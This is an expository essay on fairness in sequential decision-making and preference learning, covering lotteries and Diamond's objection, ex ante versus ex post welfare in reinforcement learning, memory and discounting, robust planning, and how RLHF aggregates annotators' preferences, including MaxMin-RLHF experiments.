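If a donated kidney could go to either of two patients and both choices would be equally good, Harsanyi's second premise, that a moral observer ranks lotteries by expected utility, implies that tossing a coin between the patients is no better than simply picking one. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected that this conflicts with what people think about fairness, since the toss gives both patients a chance. Segal, in *Randomization and Fairness Axioms and Objections*, uses the kidney case to illustrate the objection.

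Suppose a doctor has one kidney for two patients, and it is worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other. Diamond's objection is that tossing a coin is fairer than simply choosing a patient. Maximising the expected minimum doesn't address this, because one patient gets 0 with or without a toss, so the expected minimum is always 0. Tossing a fair coin does raise the lowest expected return, from 0 to 0.5. Diamond's objection therefore supports averaging over chance before comparing people.

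One reply is that a doctor who prefers tossing could never stop. Once the coin has come up for Ana, the doctor can give her the kidney or toss again, and if tossing was better than simply choosing Ana before, it still seems better now. The doctor can answer that Ben has already had his chance. But a program that plans again after the toss needs a record of that chance, or it will keep tossing.

Harsanyi's defenders can also count the procedure as part of the outcome, so that "Ana gets the kidney after a fair toss" is better than "Ana gets the kidney because the doctor likes her". This keeps the second premise. But the two outcomes may contain the same list of utilities, and anyone who then ranks one above the other has given up welfarism.

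A utilitarian who wants to agree with Diamond can instead drop Harsanyi's first premise, that each person ranks lotteries by expected utility. Suppose each patient values a 50% chance of the kidney at 0.6 times the value of getting it for certain. A coin toss is then worth 1.2 in total, while giving the kidney to either patient outright is worth 1. This works only if people value chances that way, but Diamond's objection seems to apply even if they don't.

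The philosopher John Broome explains the value of lotteries differently. According to Sharadin's *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. When two people have claims to one indivisible thing, he treats a lottery weighted by the strength of their claims as a surrogate for satisfying both. This suggests that sharing, where possible, is better than a lottery. Someone who agrees might rank the cake above the toss, and the toss above buying Ana's favourite outright.

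Neither order of operations ranks the cake first, the toss second and buying Ana's favourite last. The lowest expected return puts the toss above the cake, and the expected minimum ties the toss with buying Ana's favourite. An equal mixture of the two scores does give that ranking, with 1 for the cake, 0.75 for the toss and 0 for Ana's favourite. But the designer has to choose the proportions of the mixture, which is another moral judgement.

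Another argument for the toss doesn't depend on fairness. If the numbers are utilities in Harsanyi's sense, Ana and Ben would both rather toss the coin than have the cake. An assistant that maximises the expected minimum overrules the two people it serves, even though the choice affects nobody else. A defender of expected welfare can reply that one of them will certainly be left with nothing, and that not knowing which one doesn't make the result less unequal.

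### Scoring each run

Fan and colleagues maximise expected welfare because they don't want to call a policy fair if every run is unfair and the unfairness only averages out across runs. Unfairness within a run matters less if every run affects the same people. For example, if the same customers order every day, those served badly on Monday can be served better on Tuesday.

Their choice makes planning much harder. Fan and colleagues prove that maximising expected Nash welfare is APX-hard, so, assuming P ≠ NP, there is some level of accuracy that no efficient algorithm can guarantee. They show this by turning the problem of sharing out indivisible items, already known to be hard, into a Markov decision process. Each state offers one item, and each action gives it to one person. An efficient planner for all such processes could therefore solve every sharing problem efficiently.

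Averaging over chance first removes this difficulty. A half chance of an item then counts as much as half the item, so a planner can adjust everyone's share smoothly instead of searching through allocations of whole items. The hardness result is about the worst cases, though, and ordinary problems may be much easier.

An agent that maximises expected welfare also has a reason to remember the past, even if it can randomise. In another of Fan and colleagues' examples, chance gives one of n people a reward of 1, and the agent then gives 1 to everybody except one person of its choice. If it remembers who was lucky, it leaves that person out, and everyone finishes with 1. A stationary policy has to guess, and a wrong guess leaves somebody with 0, so its expected Nash welfare is only 1/n. But if it guesses at random, each person's expected return is 1, so the welfare of expected returns is the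 same as if it had remembered.

### Welfare Q-Learning

Q-learning is a standard algorithm that keeps a table of the estimated future return for each action in each state. After every step, it moves one entry towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Fan and colleagues' version, Welfare Q-Learning, makes two changes:

- Each entry is a list with one estimated return per person, and the best next action is the one whose list has the highest welfare.
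- When choosing what to do, the agent adds what each person has already received in the run to the estimates, and takes the action that gives the combined totals the highest welfare.

Fan and colleagues give a proof that the table always converges to a unique set of values, though they don't claim that these values lead to the best policy. The proof fails in the weekly dessert example with γ = 0.9, where no set of values is stable under the update. If Ana's favourite were the best next action, its entry would have to be (30, 0) and the entry for Ben's favourite would have to be (27, 3). But (27, 3) has the higher Nash welfare, with a product of 81 against 0, so Ana's favourite can't be best. The same argument rules out Ben's favourite. If the cake were best, its entry would be (10, 10), but the entry for Ana's favourite would be (12, 9), which has a higher product, 108 against 100.

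The proof assumes that a small change in the estimates has a small effect on the update, but a small change can make the agent switch from a list that favours Ana to one that favours Ben. The agent may still behave well, because it also uses the running totals when it acts, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

Fan and colleagues tested the algorithm on two simulated tasks, averaging the results over 50 runs. In one, a taxi serves several routes, each with its own reward. In the other, an agent gathers gold, gems and swords. They compared the algorithm with an agent that used the best fixed weights, one that switched objectives at regular intervals, and one that used the algorithm's table but ignored the running totals.

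Welfare Q-Learning achieved the highest Nash welfare in both the taxi and gathering tasks. With fixed weights, the taxi had the highest total reward but the lowest Nash welfare because it concentrated on the closest routes. Switching routes every 227 steps did nearly as well as Welfare Q-Learning. In the gathering task, raising the reward for swords to 50 made the agent with fixed weights collect swords and ignore gems, while the agent maximizing Nash welfare collected roughly the same mix as before. Welfare Q-Learning took longer to learn with more objectives.

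These results show that fixed weights are a poor way to pursue Nash welfare. They are weaker evidence about whether the order of operations matters, because none of the alternatives maximised the welfare of expected returns. Episodes also lasted 10,000 steps, which gives random variation plenty of time to average out.

### Allocation, location and consensus

Research on other problems has compared the two orders more directly, usually under the names "ex ante" (average over chance first) and "ex post" (compare people first).

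Sometimes one policy does well under both. In *Fair Dynamic Rationing*, Manshadi, Niazadeh and Rodilitz (2021) study how to ration medical supplies among states whose needs arise at different times, as a US federal agency had to early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They measure each state's outcome by its fill rate, the fraction of its need that the agency meets. Their policy divides the remaining supply in proportion to the current need and the expected future need.

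In one of their examples, two states have needs that are equally likely to be (0, 0), (1, 0) or (1, 1). There is one unit of supply, and a state that needs nothing counts as fully served. If the first state needs 1, the second has an expected need of 0.5, so the policy gives the first state two thirds of the unit. Each state's expected fill rate is then 7/9, and the expected value of the lower fill rate is 2/3. No policy can give both states a higher expected fill rate, or raise the expected value of the lower one.

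Manshadi and colleagues prove that the policy achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee under both orders, for any number of states and any ratio of expected demand to supply. But the guarantee for the expected minimum fill rate gets worse as the number of states increases, while the guarantee for the minimum expected fill rate doesn't.

The difference can be much larger when people's values are also uncertain. In Dütting, Feldman and Molina (2026), in *Fair Prophets*, people arrive one at a time, and the agent learns how much each person would benefit per unit of supply. It must decide that person's share before it sees the next person. The benchmark is a "prophet" who knows all the values in advance. If the agent knows the probabilities, it can always achieve at least the following fraction of the prophet's score under the same rule:

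| Rule | Welfare of expected utilities | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian average | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| p-mean with p between 0 and 1 | 1/2 | at least 0.193 |
| Nash welfare | 1/2 | 1 |
| p-mean with p below 0 | 1/2 | 1/n |

Nash welfare is an exception because the product of everyone's utilities equals the product of their shares times the product of their values. Equal shares maximise it whatever the values are, so knowing the future is no advantage. When p is below 0, the rules are closer to maximin, and the agent needs to give most of the supply to whoever benefits least from each unit, but it can't tell who that is until everyone has arrived. With 100 people, it can guarantee only a hundredth of what the prophet achieves.

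Averaging over chance first avoids this collapse only if the agent knows the probabilities. Dütting and colleagues prove that if the agent has to learn them from samples, then for p below 0 no finite number of samples can guarantee more than 1/n, even for the welfare of expected utilities. This is because the samples may not include a rare but important possibility.

The order also affects whether people have a reason to tell the truth. In *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (Barak and Talgam-Cohen, 2026), people report where they live, and a program decides where to build a facility that everyone wants nearby. If two people live at −1 and 1 on a road, building at the midpoint puts the facility at a distance of 1 from each. But if the second person claims to live at 3, the midpoint moves to 1, where they actually live.

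Tossing a coin to choose between the leftmost and rightmost reports removes the temptation to lie. Each person's expected distance is still 1, and the false claim would raise the second person's to 2, since the facility would be at −1 or 3. Barak and Talgam-Cohen prove that on a line this lottery always minimises the largest expected distance. However, whichever end is chosen, the person at the other end has to travel the full distance between them, twice as far as necessary.

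On a line, no truthful method can guarantee an expected largest distance below 1.5 times the minimum. One method achieves this ratio by choosing the midpoint half the time and each end a quarter of the time. On a flat map, the best ratio is at least 1.605, compared with at most 1.598 if the program averages over chance before taking the largest distance. With many dimensions, neither order allows a guarantee much better than 2, which the program can achieve by always building at one fixed person's reported location.

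Sometimes the right order depends on what the agent has to produce. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) treats writing a statement as a Markov decision process in which each action adds a token (a word or part of one). A language model represents each person's opinion, and a statement's utility for that person depends on how likely their model is to write it.

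For a random choice among statements, they maximise the Nash welfare of expected utilities. The resulting lottery is in the "core", which means that no group could do better for its members if it controlled only a share of the probability equal to its share of the people. For a single statement, they search for the text that is best for the least satisfied person. They report that this person's agreement was higher with this search than with several other methods.

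If Ana's draft, Ben's draft and a compromise had utilities in the same proportions as the three desserts, the lottery would publish Ana's draft half the time and Ben's the other half, while the search would choose the compromise. The lottery would give each person an equal chance, but the published text wouldn't be a consensus.

### When early rewards count for more

Time raises the same problem, because a return already combines rewards from different dates. In the weekly dessert example with γ = 0.9, strict alternation gave a return of 15.8 to whoever went first and 14.2 to the other person, although both got their favourite equally often. If the assistant tossed a coin to decide who went first, each person would expect 15, but one would still finish with 14.2.

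Whether this inequality is real depends on what the discount factor represents. If there is a 10 per cent chance each week that the arrangement will end, the person who goes first can expect more desserts. If the designer chose 0.9 only to keep the sum finite, the difference is a by-product of that choice, and both people average 1.5 desserts a week in the long run.

Discounting has larger effects when different people benefit at different times. With γ = 0.9 per week, a reward in 20 weeks counts for about 0.12 of the same reward now. A utilitarian agent would therefore give Ana 1 today rather than give Ben 8 in 20 weeks, because Ben's reward is worth only 0.97 after discounting. The formula weights everyone's returns equally, but it isn't impartial between people who live, or need help, at different times.

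Maximin has the opposite bias. If Ana's only reward comes today and Ben's only reward comes in 20 weeks, their discounted returns are equal only when Ben's reward is about 8.2 times Ana's. Ben counts as badly off simply because his reward comes later. A designer who wants neither bias can use long-run averages, or start each person's discounting when that person arrives.

### Fairness at the end or along the way

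Equal totals at the end of a run can hide a long period of inequality. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of sending 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. One plan sends 20,000 doses a month to country A for two months, then the same to country B. The other sends each country 10,000 doses every month. Both countries end up with 40,000 doses under either plan.

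| Thousands of doses received by the worse-off country | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Both every month | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 100 |

A planner that looks only at month 4 ranks the plans equally. A planner that applies maximin to the running totals each month and adds up the results chooses the second plan. Alamdari and colleagues call the first approach long-term fairness and the second periodic fairness. They also define bounded fairness, which checks the totals at chosen events, such as after every million doses.

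Part of the case for the second plan is about how utility is measured. People in country B may die while they wait, and doses that arrive in month 3 can't make up for that. If the utilities measured deaths and illness instead of doses, the first plan would probably look worse at the end of the run too. Periodic fairness is a separate moral commitment only if inequality during the run matters even when it leaves nobody worse off overall.

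Some people think the order matters. Suppose two people have utilities of (9, 1) this year and (1, 9) next year, perhaps because they take turns being master and servant. Each has a total of 10 over both years, the same as if they'd had (5, 5) each year. If justice concerns whole lives, the two arrangements are equally good. If it concerns each period separately, taking turns is worse because someone has only 1 in each year. But the second view depends on how long a period is. If two people alternate who gets dessert each week, the arrangement is unfair when judged weekly but fair when judged over a fortnight.

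Combining people first at each checkpoint also discards information about who was behind. Suppose two people's positions are (6, 4) at one checkpoint and (4, 6) at the next. The minimum is 4 both times, as it would be if they stayed at (6, 4). To tell these cases apart, Alamdari and colleagues propose adding up how far each person is above or below the average at each checkpoint, then comparing people's sums. The first person's sum is 0 when the two trade places and 2 when they don't.

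### How much should the agent remember?

Alamdari and colleagues judge fairness by what people have received so far, so they add a record of it to the state, like the running totals in the example with two purchases. They prove that a finite memory can track these totals if runs have a limited length, but not if the totals may grow forever.

A larger state takes longer to learn about. The FairQCM algorithm learns more from each experience by calculating what the memory and reward would have been if people had started from different totals. In one test, a shop bakes a doughnut at each of 100 steps and gives it to one of five customers, who may or may not be at the counter. Whether a customer turns up doesn't depend on who has already eaten, so the agent can learn about many possible histories from one real step. FairQCM achieved higher accumulated Nash welfare than learners with the same information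 but no imagined experiences, and than a neural network with its own memory. It also did best at balancing loans between two groups over 40 steps.

Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, recommend letting the record fade. Before adding the latest utility, the agent multiplies each person's total by a past-discount factor, which need not equal the γ it applies to future rewards:

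new total = (past-discount factor) × (old total) + (utility at this step)

With a discount factor of 0.9 and utilities of at most 1, the total cannot exceed 10, however long the run lasts. An event's weight halves about every 7 steps with a factor of 0.9, and about every 69 steps with a factor of 0.99.

In one experiment, an agent gave two items at each step to two of ten people. Two of the ten usually got more out of an item than the others. An agent with perfect memory learned to be fair in runs of up to 500 steps, but in runs of 10,000 it did no better than an agent with no memory. Agents with fading memories could still learn. For maximin, a fading factor of 0.99 worked better than 0.9.

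The experiment shows that large running totals can make one common learning algorithm fail, but not that a fair agent has to forget. Under maximin, the agent's choices depend on how far each person is ahead of the worst-off, and those gaps stay small as long as the agent is fair. Alamdari and colleagues tested a memory that stores only the gaps.

Kumar and Yeoh also give a moral reason for forgetting. Suppose Alice receives everything for ten steps because nobody else is there, and then Bob joins. An agent that equalises their totals will give Bob everything until he catches up, although Alice did him no wrong. The designer could avoid this by starting both totals when Bob arrives. A fading memory also erases real injustices. With a factor of 0.9, any deprivation keeps only about half a per cent of its weight after 50 steps. Kumar and Yeoh cite psychological evidence that people forgive old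 wrongs more readily, but this doesn't settle whether the people who suffered them have lost their claim.

### When the model is uncertain

So far, we have mostly assumed that the agent knows the probabilities or can learn them. When it can't, it has to combine several possible models of the world as well as people, chances and times. The cautious maximin rule for choosing under uncertainty, which Rawls drew on, comes from the statistician Abraham Wald.

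A robust Markov decision process applies Wald's rule to sequences of decisions. For each state and action, the designer specifies a set of possible transition probabilities instead of a single one. The planner then maximises the return under the least favourable member of the set. If the probabilities in one state can vary independently of those in another, a version of the Bellman equation still holds for a single reward:

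V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ × min over P of (sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′))]

Distributionally robust training applies the same idea to learning from data. It minimises a model's average error under the worst distribution in a chosen set, rather than its average error on the training data. If the set contains one distribution for each group of users, training minimises the average error for whichever group has the highest.

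Caution about uncertain outcomes can conflict with priority for the worst-off person. Suppose plan A gives two people utilities of (4, 4) with probability 0.9 and (1, 1) otherwise, while plan B always gives them (2, 5).

| Objective | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | 7.4 | 7 | A |
| Total in the worst case | 2 | 7 | B |
| Lowest expected return | 3.7 | 2 | A |
| Expected lowest return | 3.7 | 2 | A |
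| Lowest return in the worst case | 1 | 2 | B |

Worst-case planning for the total selects B, which leaves the first person with 2 when they could have expected 3.7. Maximin on expected returns selects A. The order in which people and chances are combined makes no difference here, because bad luck affects both people equally. The two methods disagree because worst-case planning treats the bad outcome as if it were certain.

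A less extreme planner might accept that plan A usually works but doubt the exact figure of 0.9. Suppose it considers every probability from 0.8 to 0.95. At 0.8, the least favourable case, plan A has an expected total of 6.8, so a robust utilitarian planner still chooses B, with 7. The lowest expected return under A is 3.4, so a robust maximin planner still chooses A. The two agree only if the probability is known to be above 5/6, when both choose A, or if it could be below 1/3, when both choose B.

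Worst-case planning and maximin coincide exactly when the possible models correspond to the people. Suppose a program will serve one user, who could be any of n types, and its designer has no idea which. If there is one model for each type, the worst-case return is the lowest of the types' expected returns, which is also what maximin would use if the program served all n types. Adding models that mix the types doesn't change the worst case, because a weighted average can't be lower than its lowest entry. Group-based robust training has this structure when each group's data represent that group's interests.

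The reasons still differ, since guarding against a mistake isn't the same as deciding between people. Cousins makes a similar point about generalised Gini welfare, which follows from a model of caution and also from fairness axioms that don't involve uncertainty.

A designer who wants both kinds of protection can maximise the lowest return of any person under any model. The planner can take the minimum over people or over models first, because either order finds the lowest number in the same table. In the example, a planner with this objective chooses plan B, which guarantees everyone at least 2, but the first person loses a 90 per cent chance of 4.

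## Whose interests does training on human preferences serve?

The agents discussed so far knew or could observe each person's rewards. Developers of language models can't write down how much each reader would gain from every possible reply, so they ask people to choose between replies, and a program infers a reward from the choices. The standard method pools everyone's choices as if one person had made them. If people disagree, the resulting reward is neither the sum of their utilities nor the lowest of them, and it takes little account of how strongly anyone feels.

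### From choices to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, starts with a model that has already learned to predict text. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, describe three steps:

1. Developers train the model further on examples of good replies, which gives them a reference model.
2. They use the model to generate pairs of replies to the same prompts, and annotators pick the better reply in each pair. The developers then fit a reward model, which gives each reply y a score r(y), to these choices.
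3. They train the language model by reinforcement learning to produce replies with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the reference model.

The second step relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers reply y to reply z is

P(y over z) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(z)))

This probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a difference of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a difference of 4 gives 98 per cent. The developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

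The third step trains the language model to maximise its expected score minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far its probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. At the optimum, the probability of each reply y is proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(r(y)/λ), where r(y) is the reply's score. When λ is small, a slight difference in score can therefore greatly change the model's behaviour.

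### A joke that most people like

Suppose ten people use a chatbot. Reply A contains a joke that seven of them mildly enjoy and three find humiliating, while reply B leaves the joke out. Reply A gives the seven a utility of 5 each and the three a utility of 0, and reply B gives everyone 4. Reply B has the higher total utility (40 versus 35) and the higher minimum (4 versus 0), so a utilitarian agent and a maximin agent would both choose it. An agent that maximised Nash or generalised Gini welfare would also choose B.

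The pooled reward favours A. The case adapts an example from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, who assume that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with that person's own utilities as the scores. Each of the seven then picks A 73.1 per cent of the time, and each of the three picks it 1.8 per cent of the time. If all ten compare the replies equally often, A wins

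0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 0.517

of the comparisons. To match this figure, the reward model has to score A about 0.07 higher than B. With λ = 0.01, reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of A over B by about 950.

The joke harms each of the three people four times as much as it benefits each of the seven. But the rate at which the three choose A is only about twice as far from an even split, at 48 percentage points below it compared with 23 above it for the seven. Someone who already picks B 98 per cent of the time can't pick it much more often. If the joke harmed each of the three by 400 instead of 4, A would still win 51.2 per cent of the comparisons.

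Aouad and colleagues derive a more general version of this effect. They assume that people's utilities are linear in a set of features, and that the feature differences between paired replies follow a normal distribution. The pooled reward then points in the direction of a weighted average of people's preferences. A person's weight is the average of P(1 − P) over the comparisons, where P is the probability that they pick the first reply. P(1 − P) is 0.25 when P is 0.5, 0.20 when P is 0.73 and 0.02 when P is 0.98. The weight therefore falls as a person's preferences get stronger, so their influence on the pooled reward levels off.

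### The Borda count

With three or more replies, the pooled reward also depends on which replies annotators compared. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain this in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* using a voting rule called the Borda count. A reply's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random reply from the comparison set. If there are unlimited comparisons and the reward model can give each reply any score, the pooled reward ranks replies in the order of their Borda scores.

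The proof is short. At the best fit, a small change to r(y) can't improve the fit, and setting the derivative to zero gives

Borda(y) = the average over z of 1 / (1 + exp(r(z) − r(y)))

The reward model therefore predicts each reply's overall win rate correctly, even if it gets individual pairings wrong. The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every reply, so a reply with a higher Borda score always has a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

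For example, suppose three people rank the replies A, B, C from best to worst, two people rank them B, C, A, and everyone always chooses according to their ranking. Reply A beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time. Reply B beats A only 40 per cent of the time but always beats C, so its average is 70 per cent and it gets the highest reward. Without C, reply A would come first. So whether A or B wins depends on whether C is included, even though everyone considers C worse than B.

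B has the advantage that nobody ranks it last. The Borda count tends to favour replies that many people find acceptable over replies that some love and others hate, though critics say this rewards blandness. It also guarantees nothing to a minority, as the joke shows, and its result can change if the language model generates many paraphrases of one reply.

Pooled preferences can also run in a circle. If one person ranks the replies A, B, C, a second B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. To match these results, every reply would need to score ln 2 higher than the next one in the circle, which is impossible because the differences around a circle add up to zero. The best fit gives all three the same reward. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that a more detailed description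 of the replies lets the reward model tell more of them apart but can also expose more circles that no single reward can fit. In the paper's experiments, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

Real reward models can't give every reply an independent score, because they calculate all scores from shared parameters. For rewards that are linear in fixed features, Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which the fitted reward ranks one reply below another even though every annotator prefers the first. Neither a utilitarian nor a maximin agent that knew people's utilities would make this mistake.

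### How much total utility can pooling lose?

More annotators wouldn't solve the problem with the joke. Ten people who all preferred A by 0.07 would also choose it 51.7 per cent of the time, and in that group A really would have the higher total utility. The pooled choices are the same in both cases, so no method can distinguish the two groups from those choices alone.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average utility this can cost. They put everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that a person prefers y to z with probability

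1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(y) − u(z))))

where β measures how closely choices follow utilities. At β = 5, someone who gets 1 from one reply and 0 from another picks the better one 99.3 per cent of the time. A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any policy could achieve divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst possible population. For the joke, after dividing the utilities by 5 and setting β = 5, this ratio is 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14.

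If each annotator makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

when there are many possible replies. This is about 2.5 at β = 5 and 5 at β = 10. To see why, suppose that at β = 5 about 9 per cent of people get 1 from one special reply and 0 from all the others. Everyone else gets 0 from the special reply and 0.04 from each of the others. The special reply has about 2.5 times the average utility of any other, but every reply wins half of its comparisons against every other reply. Even with unlimited annotators, a program can't identify the special reply except by luck.

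Without a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of this bound, or about 6.4 at β = 5. Gölz and colleagues prove that with the penalty it can grow exponentially with β. The following numbers fit their construction, again at β = 5:

| Reply | Utility for 97% of people | Utility for 3% of people | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1 | 0 | 0.97 |
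| Plain | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 |
| Niche | 0 | 1 | 0.03 |

The expert reply wins almost all its comparisons, but it loses 3.6 per cent of those with the niche reply and only 3.2 per cent of those with the plain reply. If the expert reply appears in the comparisons more than about 110 times as often as each of the others, this difference gives the niche reply a higher reward than the plain one. This does no harm if the language model can learn to give the expert reply. But if the reference model hardly ever produces that reply, the penalty restricts training to the other two. The trained model then favours the niche reply, which has less than a sixth of the plain reply's average utility and would lose to it in 71 per cent of direct comparisons.

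This example depends on a large mismatch between the replies that people compare and the replies that the reference model tends to give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be when the two match, as they roughly do when developers use the reference model to generate the replies that people compare.

They also show that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the lowest possible distortion in every version of their model. Instead of using a single reward, it looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of comparisons. Game theorists call this a maximin strategy, but the minimum is taken over rival policies, not over people. Nash learning would still choose the joke, which wins 51.7 per cent of the time. Its guarantee applies only to the average, and only to within a factor of about 2.5 at β = 5.

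Aouad and colleagues propose the sign estimator, which keeps the single reward but changes how developers fit it. Standard RLHF fits the reward to match the probability of each choice, while the sign estimator fits it only to predict which reply people will pick. The method correctly ranks replies by average utility if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. In a test with simulated people based on real users, which did not assume symmetry, its results differed from the population's true preferences in 8 per cent of cases, compared with 12 per cent for standard RLHF.

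Symmetry fails in the joke example because a few people would lose a lot while many would gain a little. The sign estimator also scores A above B, since A wins more than half the comparisons. It therefore doesn't fix the kind of case that Aouad and colleagues use to criticise RLHF.

### Who gains and who loses

These worst cases don't establish how much real people lose. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, fitted a separate set of preferences to each of 2,387 people who had compared pairs of language-model replies, then calculated how each person would fare under several ways of combining those preferences. They measured each person's welfare as the gain over a model that picked between the two replies at random, so a negative number meant the person would be better off with the random model.

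Both pooled RLHF and the utilitarian optimum left some people with negative welfare, so correcting the biases in the pooled reward wouldn't protect everyone.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that pooled RLHF gives each person the same average welfare as they would get from a model that answers each question by picking a random annotator and copying their choice. Their proof assumes that utilities are linear in the features, that training and use involve the same mix of questions, and that the model chooses replies with the probabilities implied by the fitted reward. On this account, RLHF is closer to a lottery over people's opinions, weighted toward those who supply more of the comparisons, than to a calculation of their total welfare.

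In theory, a lottery over annotators can lose almost all of the best possible total when a few people care intensely about something and most people weakly prefer the opposite. But this pattern didn't generally arise in the four sets of human choices that Wojtowicz and colleagues examined, and following a random person lost only a limited fraction of that total. The joke may therefore be an unusual case. This evidence is indirect, however, because the analysis infers how much people care from their choices.

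### A reward for each group

The first maximin version of RLHF came from Chakraborty and colleagues. They begin with an "impossibility result" for pooled rewards. They define a group's alignment gap as the amount by which the pooled model falls short, according to the group's own reward, of a model trained for that group alone. Their theorem is that

alignment gap ≥ C × ε × (1 − η)

where η is the group's share of the feedback, ε measures how distinctive its choices are, and C depends on the features, the policies and the strength of the penalty. If a group's share falls from 50 to 10 per cent, the bound rises by 80 per cent.

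The theorem proves less than its name suggests. It shows that when preferences are pooled, the minimum loss is larger for small, distinctive groups, but it does not show that a different single model could remove the losses. When two groups want different things, any single model, including a maximin model, must fall short of at least one group's ideal.

Their alternative has two stages. The first sorts annotators into groups and learns a reward for each group, without any information about who the annotators are:

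1. The designer decides how many groups there will be and starts with one reward model for each.
2. The program assigns each annotator to the reward model that makes their recorded choices most probable.
3. It refits each reward model to the choices of the annotators assigned to it, then repeats steps 2 and 3 until it meets a stopping rule.

In the second stage, the program calculates each group's expected reward under the current language model and finds the group with the lowest. It then takes one training step to increase that group's reward, with the usual penalty, and repeats the process. The general max-min algorithm described earlier shifts weight between people gradually, while this one puts all the weight on the worst-served group at every step.

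This approach requires knowing which choices came from the same annotator. Halpern and colleagues explain that people who are all indifferent between two replies look the same as people who are split evenly between strong opposing preferences if each person makes only one comparison. A maximin agent would treat the two cases differently. Under some assumptions about the population, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of preferences.

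### What the experiments found

The first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model, to continue film reviews. In the simulated feedback, 80 per cent of annotators wanted positive reviews and didn't care about length, while 20 per cent wanted short reviews and didn't care about tone. A model trained on one pooled reward wrote positive but long reviews, whereas the MaxMin-RLHF model wrote positive, short ones. Like the earlier maze test, this was an easy test of fairness, because neither group had to give anything up.

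The second experiment used Tulu2-7B, a larger model, and three pairs of groups with contrasting preferences. GPT-4 played the part of the annotators. For one of the pairs, Chakraborty and colleagues varied the relative size of the groups and measured how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
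| 1:1 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 2:1 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| 6:1 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| 10:1 | 0.72 | 0.42 |

When the majority outnumbered the minority 10 to 1, the reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss would have. The reported overall accuracy falls from 0.69 to 0.57, but these figures give both groups equal weight. Weighted by group size, accuracy at 10:1 would still be 0.69, so a developer who tested the reward model on a representative sample of users would see no decline.

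They then trained language models and compared their replies to 50 test prompts with those of the original Tulu2-7B. GPT-4 judged which reply each group would prefer. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won, first for the majority and then for the minority:

| Training | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 and 60.0 | 54.5 and 56.0 | 57.8 and 55.6 |
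| One reward, 1:1 | 56.0 and 52.0 | 53.7 and 54.0 | 55.9 and 52.6 |
| One reward, 10:1 | 55.1 and 45.1 | 54.0 and 46.0 | 56.0 and 45.0 |

Training on a pooled reward at 10:1 left the minority worse off than with the original model, while MaxMin-RLHF improved results for both groups in every pair. But the comparison with the 10:1 row probably exaggerates the benefit of the maximin objective, because MaxMin-RLHF seems to have learned its rewards from equal numbers of annotators in each group. The 1:1 row is a fairer comparison, and there MaxMin-RLHF's advantage for the second group is 2 to 8 percentage points, down from 10 to 15.

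With only 50 prompts, chance typically moves a win rate by about 7 points. The advantage over the 10:1 models appears in all three pairs, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the advantage over the 1:1 models could easily be noise. The program sorted the annotators perfectly after four rounds, but this was also an easy test. There were exactly two groups, the program was given that number, and GPT-4 was following instructions to prefer different things. Real people differ in many ways at once and may not fall into clear groups.

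### What it costs to protect the worst-served

The evidence on maximin with real annotators comes from calculation, not from training a model. Wojtowicz and colleagues used the preferences of their 2,387 annotators to find the highest total welfare possible with no one below a chosen floor. If the floor is the highest level that everyone can reach together, the result is a maximin policy, with ties broken in favour of the total. The floors removed the worst losses, but average welfare fell as the floor rose. Most of that fall came from protecting a small number of people who would otherwise have been below the floor. If the fitted preferences are right, this shows that a model could protect the worst-off annotators, but it doesn't test whether MaxMin-RLHF would find such a model.

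In their framework, one annotator can prevent a model from being better for anyone than choosing replies at random. A person's gain from a model is the sum, over the features, of how far the model favours each feature times how much that person values it. If one annotator's values are the exact opposite of the average, their gain is the average gain with its sign reversed. A floor of zero on everyone's gain then means that the average can't be above zero, so everyone's gain must be exactly zero. Maximin leads to the same result, because random choice already guarantees everyone zero.

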